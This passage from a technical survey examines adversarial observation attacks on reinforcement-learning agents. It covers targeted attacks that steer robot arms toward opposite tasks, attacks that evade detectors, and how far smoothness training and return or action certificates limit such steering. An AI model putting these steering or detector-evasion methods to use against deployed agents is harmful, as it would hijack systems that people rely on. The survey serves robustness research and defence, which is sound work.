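The attack tries only to lower the victim's reward, so we can't tell from a score of −21 on Pong whether an attacker could have chosen how the agent lost. The share of changed actions is a little more informative. With DP-DQN on Freeway, PA-AD at 15/255 changed the agent's action in 10 percent of steps, SHIFT-O in 23 percent and SHIFT-I in 51 percent. An attacker who can change half of an agent's actions has more opportunity to steer it, but steering requires causing particular actions at particular moments, and Sun and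 colleagues did not test whether the attacks could do that.

### When the designer guesses the budget too low

A designer can anticipate the right type of false observation but underestimate its size. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning* points out that SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN require the attack budget to be known before training, and that agents trained for 1/255 are ineffective against larger budgets. RADIAL-DQN, for example, collapsed on RoadRunner at three times its training budget. A guarantee for 1/255 does not apply at 3/255, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted.

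A guarantee could weaken more gradually if the designer proved a limit on sensitivity that held everywhere, such as $D_{TV} \le L\varepsilon$ for some constant $L$ and every budget $\varepsilon$. Doubling the budget would then only double the bound. This helps little because the bounds are already so high. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total variation distance of 0.005, Theorem 5 limits the loss to 99 times the largest reward. Doubling the budget raises the limit to 198 times that reward, and no attack can cause a loss of more than 200 times that reward.

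DP-DQN depends less on anticipating the attack correctly. It uses the agent's recent history to infer which true states are possible, then picks the action with the best worst-case value across them. On Atari games, a single agent trained for perturbations of 1/255 outperformed SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN at 15/255, but it scored slightly lower when the attack was weak or absent. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separates the effect of this cautious choice of action from that of cautious training. Training on attacked data with an ordinary learning target did about as well as standard Q-learning, which suggests that exposure to attacks alone contributes little. Although DP-DQN tolerated larger noise than it was trained for, it failed against SHIFT, which changes what the image shows.

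### New attacks from inside the set

A new attack can defeat a robust agent without going outside the perturbation set. The researchers behind WocaR-RL give an example: Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study false observations that can change only gradually. If $p_t$ is the amount added to the true observation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

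$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert p_t - p_{t+1} \rVert \le \bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is usually a fifth of $\varepsilon$. Wind, for example, tends to keep blowing in roughly the same direction.

The second condition only restricts the attacker, so the worst gradual attack cannot do more damage than the worst attack the ordinary budget allows. Yet when Liang and colleagues relaxed this condition, the learned attacks on WocaR-PPO did less damage. The less restricted attacker failed to find the best attacks available to it, the same weakness that PA-AD exposed in ATLA.

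The proposed remedy, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of victims and attackers and trains each new victim against a mixture of the attackers. Under gradual attacks, its average return was 45 percent higher than that of the strongest alternative. A more thorough search can fix this kind of failure, but searching within $B(s)$ cannot find observations outside it, such as one with a pedestrian missing.

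### Why defenders still want a limit

Supporters of robust training can reply that every guarantee needs a stated set of attacks. An agent that uses its observations will act differently on some false observation, so no useful agent can resist all false observations. When a designer specifies a perturbation set and a budget, others can check the designer's claim and see which attacks it leaves out.

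Protection against some attacks is also useful if the remaining ones are harder to carry out. SHIFT, for example, needs a separate diffusion model for each environment, access to the victim's policy and value estimates, and the true state at every moment. It takes about 0.2 seconds to produce an image, roughly ten times as long as the standard noise attacks. But Korkmaz's edits need none of this, so robust training still leaves some very easy ways to make an agent fail.

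The designer can train the defence on such edits once they are known. Sun and colleagues retrained DMBP's diffusion model on randomly rotated and shifted images. The defended agent then won at Pong by 20 points with images rotated 3 degrees, and by about 19 with images shifted two pixels in one direction and one in the other. This supports the sceptics' description of robust defences, since DMBP handled the edits it had trained on, but it also shows that designers can extend the list of attacks they anticipate.

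A designer who uses smoothness regularisation does not have to anticipate a targeted attacker's aim. Extending the perturbation set to small rotations, for example, makes those rotations harder to use for any purpose.

Some sceptics prefer to detect false observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, argue that complete robustness may be impossible and propose a test that runs while the agent is in use. An attacker usually finds a false observation by searching close to the true one until the agent strongly prefers a different action. The search tends to end where a further small step would barely strengthen that preference. The detector takes a small step from each observation and compares the change in the agent's preferences with the change predicted by a linear estimate. It raises an alarm if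 the difference is far from its average during normal play.

A detector of this kind doesn't depend on the attacker's aim, so it could catch an attempt to open the window as easily as an attempt to make the arm fail. But it does depend on how the attacker produced the observation, because the reasoning behind it assumes a local search around the true image. Rotated screens and frames from a diffusion model aren't produced that way. Sun and colleagues tried two other detectors, which look for unusual jumps between successive frames. Both caught noise attacks with a budget of 15/255 but missed SHIFT.

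## Does a guaranteed return limit steering?

Several robust agents did well until someone built a stronger attack. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) aims to end this cycle with proofs that cover every attack in a stated perturbation set. One kind of proof, an *action certificate*, shows that no observation in the perturbation set changes the victim's action in a given state, or changes it by more than a stated amount. The other kind, a *return certificate*, shows that the victim's return stays above a stated floor under every permitted attack.

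A return certificate covers a whole episode instead of a single decision, which makes it more valuable against an attacker who wants the victim to fail. But it only guarantees a minimum return, which may rule out very little if the attacker has another aim.

### Proving that an action will not change

The Q-value bounds that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN compute during training can certify a DQN agent's action if the preferred action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound. Because the bounds are loose, an attack may be unable to change the action even when this test fails. When Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN on Pong with gradient search instead of convex relaxation, they could not certify any actions, but the agent still won every game by 21 points under attack. For a robot with continuous actions, almost any change in the observation changes the action slightly, so the bounds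 can only prove a limit on the size of that change.

Wu and colleagues took another route, *randomised smoothing*. Their agent makes many copies of each observation, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the resulting Q-values:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[Q(s+\Delta,a)\big].$$

It then takes the action with the highest average. Two nearby observations produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much, however erratic the network is. Let $a_1$ be the best action and $a_2$ the runner-up, and suppose that all Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$. Then no change to the observation smaller than

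$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big], \qquad q_i=\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_i)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

can alter the choice. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A change of size $d$ moves each $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ by at most $d/\sigma$, so it shrinks the lead of the best action by at most $2d/\sigma$, and $r$ is the size at which the lead could reach zero.

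Suppose the Q-values range from 0 to 10 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If the two best averages are 8 and 5, $r$ is 0.042. If they are 8 and 7.9, $r$ is 0.0018. A larger $\sigma$ makes the averages steadier but also brings them closer together, so the designer has to look for a value that balances the two effects.

These radii measure the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 screen by 1/255 gives a length of 0.33, about eight times the larger radius in the example. Certificates from smoothing and from network bounds can therefore apply to very different attackers even when both budgets look small.

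The agent can only estimate the averages from a limited number of noisy copies. Wu and colleagues account for the sampling error by using a lower limit for the best action and an upper limit for the runner-up, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. The certificate also applies only to the agent that averages, not to the original network.

### Proving a floor under the return

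In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought that certifying a return was impossible for most tasks because environments and their rewards are too complex to analyse. Smoothing avoids this analysis by running the environment many times.

For this purpose the victim adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the single noisy result. An attacker has to choose the false observation before seeing the noise. If the attack is small compared with the noise, the victim could easily have received the same noisy observation with no attack at all. For one false observation at a distance $D$ from the true one, the total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without the attack is $2\Phi(D/2\sigma)-1$. Everything that happens afterwards depends on the attack only through that noisy observation, so the distance between whole episodes is no larger. A simple floor follows:

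$$J(\pi\circ\nu) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - (J_{\max}-J_{\min})\Big[2\Phi\Big(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average return of the noisy victim without an attack, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest returns an episode can bring.

An attacker will usually falsify more than one observation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) handled this by showing that the proof can replace an attack that spreads its budget over the episode with one that uses it all on the first observation. $D$ is then the length of all the changes in the episode taken together.

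Later methods get higher floors by using more than the range of possible returns. The method of Mu and colleagues (2024), which Li and colleagues adapt, works roughly as follows:

1. The noisy victim plays a modest number of episodes without an attack, and the algorithm records their returns.
2. The budget and the noise determine how far an attack can move the probabilities of different episodes.
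3. An optimisation with only two unknowns looks for the shift within that distance that lowers the average return most.
4. The victim plays a larger number of episodes, from which the algorithm calculates the floor, with an allowance for sampling error.

In the 2026 version, the floor holds with 99 percent confidence, assuming the attacker alters only the first observation. Wu and colleagues also have a method that doesn't use smoothed episodes. It uses action certificates to find the states where an attack might change the action, then follows every possible change from there. This can give a tighter floor but takes much more searching.

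Floors from smoothing are much weaker than they look beside the usual experiments, because their budget covers a whole episode, while the attacker in those experiments gets a fresh budget at every step. Changing each of 1,000 observations by an amount $e$ uses a total of about $32e$. The noise in Li and colleagues' lunar-landing task had a standard deviation of 0.05, and they calculated floors for total budgets of up to 1. At a budget of only 0.2, their formula allows a total variation distance of 0.95, so almost every episode could end differently.

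What is new in their work is a floor that also takes account of risk. In place of the average return, they use

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta<0,$$

which is lower when the return $G$ varies more. Suppose one behaviour always earns 100 and another earns 0 or 200 with equal probability. Both average 100, but at $\beta=-0.01$ the second is worth only about 57. A risk-sensitive floor of 90 would therefore rule out the gamble, while an ordinary floor of 90 would not.

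Training for caution generally raised the guaranteed return, especially at larger attack budgets, but too much caution lowered it again. In a machine-maintenance task, the cautious agent repaired the machine earlier, so misreading the machine's condition changed the agent's decision less often. The guaranteed return rose because decisions were steadier, which should also make steering harder, but the published guarantees cover only the return.

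### Two roads with the same return

Consider a car that makes only one decision, at a fork. The north and south roads both earn a return of exactly 100. The car normally goes north, but one of the permitted false observations makes it go south, past a shop the attacker owns. The attacker's reward is 1 if the car passes the shop and 0 otherwise.

No attack can lower this car's return, so a certificate guaranteeing a return of at least 100 holds. Yet the attack raises the attacker's reward from 0 to 1, the highest possible value, so even the best possible return certificate does not limit steering here. A risk-sensitive floor makes no difference, because the two roads also carry the same risk.

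The example reaches a limit that applies to every return certificate. Under attack, the victim follows the combined policy $\pi\circ\nu$, and the certificate guarantees that this policy's return is at least the floor $F$. The attacker therefore cannot do better than

$$J_{\text{adv}}(\pi\circ\nu) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'}\big\{J_{\text{adv}}(\pi') : J(\pi')\ge F\big\},$$

the highest attacker's reward among all behaviours whose return meets the floor. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, the right side is at most $-F$, and the certificate gives the protection it was made for. If the attacker's favourite behaviour already meets the floor, the right side is the most the attacker could ever want.

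Between these extremes, protection depends on what the attacker's success costs the victim. Suppose that no episode can earn more than $G_{\max}$ and that an episode in which the attacker succeeds earns at least $c$ less than that. If the attacker succeeds in a share $p$ of episodes, the average return is at most $G_{\max}-pc$. This must be at least $F$, so

$$p \le \frac{G_{\max}-F}{c}.$$

For a car with a highest possible return of 100 and a certified floor of 90, the limits are:

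| What the attacker wants | Cost to the car's return | Highest share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the shop on an equally good road | 0 | 100% |
| Pass the shop on a slightly slower road | 2 | 100% |
| Wait at a crossing to cause a traffic jam | 40 | 25% |
| Crash | 150 | 7% |

As the last row shows, an ordinary floor applies to the average return. An attacker who causes a crash in one episode out of 15 and leaves the others alone does not push that average below the floor.

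The limit also depends on the best possible return, not the return the victim usually earns. If a better driver could earn 130, the same floor of 90 would allow a loss of 40 points instead of 10, and crashes that lose 180 points each would be possible in 22 percent of episodes. A floor close to a mediocre agent's own clean return may therefore still allow a lot of steering.

Yamabe and colleagues argue that defences based on the victim's reward offer little protection against an attacker whose aim is unrelated to that reward. The example of the two roads supports this, but their main experiments support it less clearly, because a robot arm that opens the window can hardly earn the full reward for closing it. A high enough guaranteed minimum return on the closing task would have ruled out this kind of steering, if anyone could have proved such a guarantee against an attacker who may shift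 every reading at every step.

### What the proof covers beyond the floor

They also describe certified defences, including *CROP*, as guarantees of the victim's reward. This leaves out *CROP*'s action certificates, which are not stated in terms of the reward, and the intermediate results in the proof of a lower bound on return.

The floor from smoothing follows from a limit on how much an attack can change the probabilities of whole episodes. That limit applies to any event in an episode, so an attack can raise the probability of passing the shop by at most $2\Phi(D/2\sigma)-1$. If $D$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, this is 4 percentage points, whichever road the car normally takes. Like Theorem 5 for steady policies, the limit holds whatever the attacker's aim. Li and colleagues state their result only for the return, but extending it to other events requires no extra assumption.

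Keeping the limit low also requires a lot of noise. If the attacker can change each of 1,000 observations, a limit of 4 percentage points takes noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ about 316 times the length of each change, which may leave the agent unable to do its task. The limit rises to 38 percentage points when the attacker's total budget equals $\sigma$, and to 95 when the budget is four times $\sigma$.

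A designer who reports only a lower bound on return leaves out this information. The same recorded episodes could instead give an upper bound on the probability of any outcome the designer can recognise, such as leaving the planned route.

### Attacks that leave the return intact

A version of the equal-roads problem is built into safe reinforcement learning, which measures safety violations separately from reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that obeys the safety rules. Such a policy must break the rules, but it meets any return floor that an obedient agent could meet, so no return certificate for an obedient agent can rule it out.

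Their reward-increasing attack draws the victim towards tempting behaviour. The victims had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, or circle without leaving a safe area:

| Robot and task | Robust training | Reward: no attack; attack | Safety cost: no attack; attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | None | 561; 625 | 0.2; 184 |
| Drone, running | None | 346; 359 | 0; 79 |
| Car, circling | None | 447; 296 | 1.3; 89 |
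| Car, circling | Smoothness penalty | 436; 469 | 0.3; 94 |
| Drone, circling | None | 707; 122 | 4.6; 20 |

On the running task, the car earned more reward under attack than without it, so even a certificate guaranteeing the full clean reward would have held throughout. On the circling task, the attack lowered the reward of agents without robust training, so a guaranteed reward of at least 400 for the car would have ruled out the attack. Smoothness regularisation removed this drop for the car but did not remove the harm. The regularised car earned more reward under attack than without it, and its safety cost was slightly higher than the unregularised car's.

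The attacker here sought reward rather than a behaviour chosen in advance, so the results show unsafe behaviour without a loss of return but do not show full control over the robots' behaviour. This limitation hardly matters for an attacker who only wants a robot to break its speed limit.

One remedy is to set an upper bound on the harm as well as a lower bound on the return. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the safety cost that depends on how much the policy's action probabilities can change within the perturbation set. At a discount factor of 0.99, their bound is below the highest possible cost only if no permitted observation changes those probabilities by more than about 0.0025, which is even stricter than the threshold of 0.01 in Theorem 5. Such a bound also covers only the harms that the designer has specified.

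Return can also rise under attack because most agents do not play perfectly. Hussenot and colleagues raised a victim's score by making it copy a better player. Even attacks meant to lower return sometimes raise it. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary humanoid robot earned 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 under one such attack, and 5,648 under random noise. The returns varied a lot between episodes, so some of this may be chance. Oikarinen and colleagues saw similar increases in several games and point out that an agent's original actions need not be the best available.

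### One open decision can be enough

Action certificates do not have this weakness, because they do not involve anyone's reward. Suppose that in every state an agent can reach without an attack, a certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget can change its action. An attacked agent then takes its usual action in the first state, so it moves to a state it could have reached without the attack. The same holds at every later step, so such an attack cannot change the agent's behavior, whatever the attacker's aim.

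This argument holds only if there is a certificate at every step, and the best agents do not always have one. For a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues could certify 100 percent of the actions their SA-DQN agents took on Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent on BankHeist and 47.5 percent on RoadRunner.

A share of 98.4 percent leaves about 16 open decisions in every 1,000. An attacker who changes one of them may bring the agent to a state it never visited when the designer measured the share, and the share along the new path could be anything. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" because this kind of training gives no certificates for unseen data.

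One uncertified decision can be enough for an attacker to steer the agent, even if every later decision is certified. Suppose the car from the earlier example makes 100 decisions on its trip, and all are certified except the one at the fork. Then 99 percent of its decisions are certified, but the attacker can still send it past the shop every time. The attacker's control depends on which decisions are uncertified and where they lead. Wu and colleagues found that in Pong, states with strong and weak certificates alternate regularly, so an attacker would know when to attack.

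### Following every action an attacker might cause

To take account of where open decisions lead, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a measure called *Greedy Worst-Case Reward*. It uses the network bounds to simulate an attack without searching for a single false observation. At each step:

1. The algorithm calculates a lower and an upper limit for the value of every action within the perturbation set.
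2. It keeps every action whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. This set, $\Gamma(s)$, includes all the actions an attacker could cause.
3. It makes the agent take the action in $\Gamma(s)$ with the lowest ordinary Q-value.
4. It adds the reward to the total and repeats the procedure in the next state.

The result is not a guaranteed lower bound on the return, because the action with the lowest Q-value now may not lead to the worst episode. That Q-value assumes the attack will stop. Finding a guaranteed bound requires following every action in $\Gamma(s)$ at every step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Oikarinen and colleagues call the outcome of this full search the *Absolute Worst-Case Reward*, which certifies a minimum return if both the agent and the environment are deterministic.

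The full search was feasible only on a very small problem, determining whether a Freeway agent scores its first point within 80 frames. The greedy measure agreed with the full search in every episode at three of five budgets. At the other two, it agreed in 37 of 40 episodes and was too optimistic in the other three.

The greedy measure ranks agents quite differently from the share of certified actions. These are Oikarinen and colleagues' results at a budget of 1/255, including their own retest of SA-DQN:

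| Game | SA-DQN, actions certified | SA-DQN, greedy worst case | RADIAL-DQN, actions certified | RADIAL-DQN, greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 89.4% | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 99.8% | 33.3 |
| BankHeist | 97.6% | 1,197 | 98.1% | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner | 60.2% | 0 | 99.4% | 45,770 |

On Pong, RADIAL-DQN left one action in ten open with no effect on its greedy score. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN's greedy score was 0, although SA-DQN scored 44,300 under a real attack with the same budget. That attack may have missed the worst false observations, or the loose bounds may have put actions into $\Gamma(s)$ that no attacker could cause. The true worst case could lie anywhere between the two scores.

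The Pong result is more interesting for steering. The agent has a perfect score in the worst case, yet a tenth of all its actions are open to change. This combination would let an attacker choose how the agent plays while it keeps winning.

The set $\Gamma(s)$ could also show how far such an attacker might get. Oikarinen and colleagues don't propose this, but the only change needed is to search for the attacker's reward instead of the victim's loss:

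$$U(s) = \max_{a\in\Gamma(s)}\Big\{R_{\text{adv}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

Because $\Gamma(s)$ contains every action an attacker can cause, no permitted attack can achieve more than $U(s)$. With a full search, this bound would be a certificate against one particular aim. A greedy search, or a network trained to estimate $U$, would take much less computation but would not give a certificate, since either might miss the attacker's best plan. The method also needs a short list of actions, so it suits games better than robot control.

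The designer would still have to specify the attacker's aim, but only roughly, by setting $R_{\text{adv}}$ to 1 for entering any state on a list of unwanted ones and to 0 for everything else. For the car at the fork, $\Gamma$ contains both north and south, and $U$ is 1, which shows that an attack could send the car past the shop. A guaranteed return of 100 does not show this. If training widened the gap between the two Q-values until only north remained in $\Gamma$, $U$ would fall to 0, proving that no permitted attack can send the car past the shop.

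## What happened when robustly trained agents were attacked with a target

Searching through every action an attacker could cause works for a game with few possible moves, but not for a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously. For robot arms, the evidence on steering the agent comes from training attackers to pursue a chosen goal and measuring how well they achieve it.

In the largest comparison of this kind, arms trained with a smoothness penalty were hard to steer, while arms trained against learned attackers were often about as easy to steer as arms with no robust training. This ranking was fairly clear, but the reason for it is less clear, because the attacker's success also ruined the victim's own task.

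### Four ways to train a targeted attacker

The simplest method starts from a target policy, $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$, which specifies what the victim should do in each state. At every time step, the attacker looks for the permitted observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target policy's:

$$\hat s = \arg\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\hat s) - \pi_{\text{tgt}}(s) \rVert^2 .$$

Yamabe and colleagues use 30 gradient steps for each observation. The gradients run through the victim's network, so the attacker needs a copy of it. The method doesn't plan ahead, so its attacks on earlier observations don't prepare for a decisive moment when the attacker can't induce the right action.

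An attacker who can write down a reward for the desired behaviour can instead train the ordinary learned attacker or PA-AD on that reward. Both methods plan over a whole episode, but only PA-AD needs access to the victim's network.

Writing a suitable reward can be difficult, and showing the behaviour a few times is often easier. The Behavior Imitation Attack, or BIA, which Yamabe and colleagues introduced, learns from such demonstrations. It adds a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a step came from the attacked victim and not from a demonstration. One round of training works like this:

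1. The attacker shows the victim false observations within the budget, and the victim acts on them for a batch of steps.
2. The discriminator learns to tell these steps from the demonstrated ones.
3. The attacker receives a reward of $-\log D(s,a)$ for each step, which is high when the victim's behaviour looks like a demonstration.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the attacker to earn more of this reward.

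Like the ordinary learned attacker, this attacker can be trained without passing gradients through the victim. In a second version, the discriminator compares only successive states, so the attacker doesn't need to see the victim's actions. Both versions still need access to a victim during training, which took about six hours on a fast graphics processor.

The main experiments used 20 demonstration episodes. Four worked nearly as well, but one episode did not cover the different starting positions. The attack's performance also tends to match the quality of the demonstrations. When the demonstrations of closing a window scored only 803, the attacked arm scored 777.

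Some behaviours are easier to judge than to perform. The attack in *RAT* therefore learns from comparisons between pairs of short recordings, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. It fits a reward $\hat r$ so that the probability of preferring the first recording is

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} .$$

An "intention policy" then learns to earn this reward in the victim's environment. The attacker learns to bring the victim's action probabilities close to the intention policy's, and another network sets how much each state counts. The attacker needs access to the victim's network and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, depending on the task.

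The intention policy is the most important part of the attack. Without it, the attack's success rate at making a robot arm open a tap fell from 84 percent to zero. Removing the network that weights the states made little difference on that task.

### Results against arms without robust training

Yamabe and colleagues tested six attacks on arms trained with ordinary PPO. Each arm had learned one task, and the attacker wanted it to perform the opposite one. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the attacker's task succeeded, averaged over ten tasks:

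| Attack | How the attacker specifies the behaviour | What the attacker needs from the victim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Not at all | Nothing | 2% |
| Matching one step at a time | Target policy | Its network | 11% |
| PA-AD | Reward | Its network | 39% |
| Ordinary learned attacker | Reward | Its observations and actions | 58% |
| BIA | Demonstrations | Its observations and actions | 58% |
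| BIA without seeing actions | Demonstrations | Its observations | 55% |

Planning ahead mattered more than access to the network. The attack that matched the target one step at a time did badly even though it had full access, and a larger budget did not always fix this. Even with a budget of 10, which lets each reading move by ten standard deviations, it did worse on some tasks than BIA did with a budget of 0.3.

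The results behind the averages differed widely between tasks. On seven tasks, at least one attack succeeded in half or more of the episodes. On the other three (opening a window, a drawer and a tap), no attack succeeded in more than 12 percent of episodes.

The preference-based attack was even more successful on similar tasks. Across eight pairs of opposite behaviours, *RAT* reports an average success rate of 91 percent, including 86 percent for opening a drawer, which none of the six attacks above achieved. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the victims were trained with a different algorithm and the budget of 0.1 may not be on the same scale as the 0.3 that Yamabe and colleagues allowed. Still, they suggest that an arm can appear safe only because no one has tried an effective attack on it.

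The same attack worked on agents that had learned from recordings rather than by trial and error. It made a simulated half-cheetah run backwards and a two-legged walker balance on one foot.

### Ten arms pushed towards the opposite task

The main test of robust training uses Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The agent receives 39 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the object, and outputs four numbers to control the arm. Yamabe and colleagues chose five pairs of opposite tasks, such as locking and unlocking a door. Either task in a pair could be the victim's, with the other as the attacker's goal, so there were ten combinations.

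For every combination, they trained victims with ordinary PPO and with several defences built for untargeted attackers. They then ran the six attacks against each victim for 50 episodes at a budget of 0.3. The table shows the highest average attacker's reward among the six attacks, so lower numbers mean better resistance. It includes only the six tasks on which at least one attack steered the arm trained with ordinary PPO in more than 60 percent of episodes, because a low score is little evidence of resistance if the attacks also fail without a defence.

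| What the attacker wanted | Arm trained for that task | PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA | Regret-based | WocaR | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 4,543 | 4,505 | 4,378 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 |
| Close the drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 |
| Close the tap | 4,754 | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 |
| Press the handle | 4,546 | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 |
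| Pull the handle | 4,442 | 4,268 | 534 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 |
| Unlock the door | 4,690 | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 4,545 | 3,234 | 2,860 | 2,501 | 2,349 | 1,687 | 765 |
| Average under random noise | – | 972 | 979 | 847 | 761 | 831 | 575 |

These figures come from the individual attack results. The published summary of best attacks sometimes lists a number below the highest score among the six attacks. For example, when an attacker tried to make the PA-ATLA arm open the tap, the summary lists 2,358, although matching one step at a time scored 2,832. Correcting such cases raises some averages slightly but does not change the order of the six methods.

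SA-PPO, which uses smoothness regularisation, did best by a wide margin. Random noise gives a rough idea of what an arm scores on the attacker's task without steering. Compared with random noise, the best attack gained an average of 2,262 points against ordinary PPO, 1,881 against ATLA and only 190 against SA-PPO. More than half of SA-PPO's total came from a single task, pressing the handle.

Training against learned attackers (ATLA) gave much less protection. An attacker scored above 4,000 on five of the ten tasks against the ATLA arm, and on four against the ordinary PPO arm. ATLA seems to have made one arm easier to steer. When the attacker's goal was to open the tap, the best attack scored 3,031 against ordinary PPO and 4,383 against ATLA, close to the 4,544 scored by an arm trained to open it.

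WocaR, which applies its smoothness penalty mainly where the choice of action matters to the victim's return, came between the two groups. Much of the gap between WocaR and SA-PPO comes from the drawer task, where the attacker had complete control of the WocaR arm and none of the SA-PPO arm. But the SA-PPO arm had lost more than half of its clean return on that task. Without the drawer task, the averages are 1,333 for WocaR and 850 for SA-PPO, so SA-PPO still did better, but by about half as much.

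A separate experiment makes it more likely that steadiness itself was responsible. Yamabe and colleagues varied the weight of the smoothness penalty and attacked each SA-PPO agent. The best score for an attacker trying to get the window closed was 4,505 with no penalty, 1,452 at a weight of 0.03, 987 at 0.1 and 472 at 0.2. Heavier penalties did not lower the score further, presumably because the attacker was already gaining almost nothing.

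### Wrong aim or weak training?

In their conference presentation, Yamabe and colleagues describe adversarial training as ineffective against targeted attacks because the designer cannot anticipate the attacker's aim. This argument is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit these ten tasks very well.

The arm trained with ATLA to open the window earned a return of 4,169 without an attack. Under attack, it scored 4,378 at closing the window, which is nearly perfect. An arm that is closing a window earns very little for opening it, so the attack must also have eliminated most of the arm's return on its original task.

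An untargeted attacker could have used the same false observations, so the ATLA arm was highly vulnerable to the kind of attack it had trained against. It would have failed here even if both attackers had shared the same goal.

The choice of network may explain part of this weakness. In the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ATLA beat SA-PPO on all four robots only when it had both memory and a smoothness penalty. Yamabe and colleagues gave every defence a plain network without memory, and their description of ATLA mentions no smoothness penalty, so they may have tested it in a form already known to be weak. The low returns of the ATLA and PA-ATLA arms in *RAT* may also be a sign of weak training.

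The handle-pulling task is an exception that supports this reading. The best attack scored 4,268 against the ordinary arm but only 534 against ATLA and 512 against PA-ATLA. When training against an attacker that tries to make the agent fail works, it seems able to also stop attacks that steer the agent towards the opposite task.

A better test of the wrong-aim explanation would give the attacker an aim that barely lowers the victim's return, such as making a car pass a shop, and would report both the attacker's reward and the victim's return under attack. If the victim's return stayed high while the attacker achieved its aim, the objective would be at fault. Yamabe and colleagues don't report the arms' returns under attack. Their experiments with walking robots include an attacker that raises the victim's reward, but there they compare only time-discounted training with ordinary PPO.

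The results for the regret-based agents are similarly hard to interpret. The method had no public code, so Yamabe and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They also chose each victim's training settings by its clean return, without checking which settings gave the most robustness. Either decision could have put a defence at a disadvantage.

### How hard the attackers searched

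The low scores against SA-PPO may partly reflect attackers that failed to learn, rather than the agent's robustness. When the attacker's goal was to close the window, random noise scored 478 against SA-PPO, while both versions of BIA scored 21. When the goal was to close the tap, random noise scored 1,253 and BIA scored about 450. An attacker can always add random noise, so these imitation attacks were far from the best available.

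Yamabe and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker's training can collapse if the victim barely responds to false observations, because the victim's behaviour then seldom resembles the demonstrations. An explicit reward gives the attacker more useful guidance because it reflects even slight movements of the arm in the right direction. The reward-maximising attacks did hold up better. However, the ordinary learned attacker scored 485 on the window, only seven points above random noise, so either the arm was extremely hard to steer or this attacker failed too.

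The second possibility deserves attention because ATLA agents also looked robust until PA-AD appeared. The evidence that SA-PPO resists targeted attacks comes from only six attack methods, which include random noise but not the preference-based attack from *RAT*. A more demanding test could also start with an arm that has a very light smoothness penalty, train an attacker that succeeds against it, and then let the attacker adapt as the penalty increases.

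Even among the existing results, SA-PPO's protection was incomplete. On the handle-pressing task, BIA averaged 1,619 with a standard deviation of 2,099 between episodes. Scores range from zero to roughly 4,700, so this standard deviation is close to the largest possible for that average. Most episodes must therefore have ended near zero or near the maximum, which suggests that the attacker got the handle pressed in about one episode out of three. Success rates would show whether this is right, but Yamabe and colleagues report them only for the ordinary arms.

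The standard deviations also describe variation between episodes, not between training runs, which can differ widely in robustness. Any single entry in the table could easily reflect chance differences between runs. The gap between SA-PPO and ATLA, which averages more than 2,000 points over ten tasks, is too large and too regular to be explained that way.

The comparison also omits RADIAL, whose penalty is designed to allow changes of action that reduce the victim's reward only slightly, and agents certified by randomised smoothing. It covers only agents whose observations consist of a few dozen numbers.

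Yamabe and colleagues did try images on a smaller problem, in which an agent finds its way through a grid to a goal. They stopped its training early, and the attacker's aim was to make it reach the goal faster. These are the rewards on the smaller of two grids, where the highest possible score was 0.96:

| What the agent observes | No attack | Ordinary learned attacker | BIA | PA-AD |
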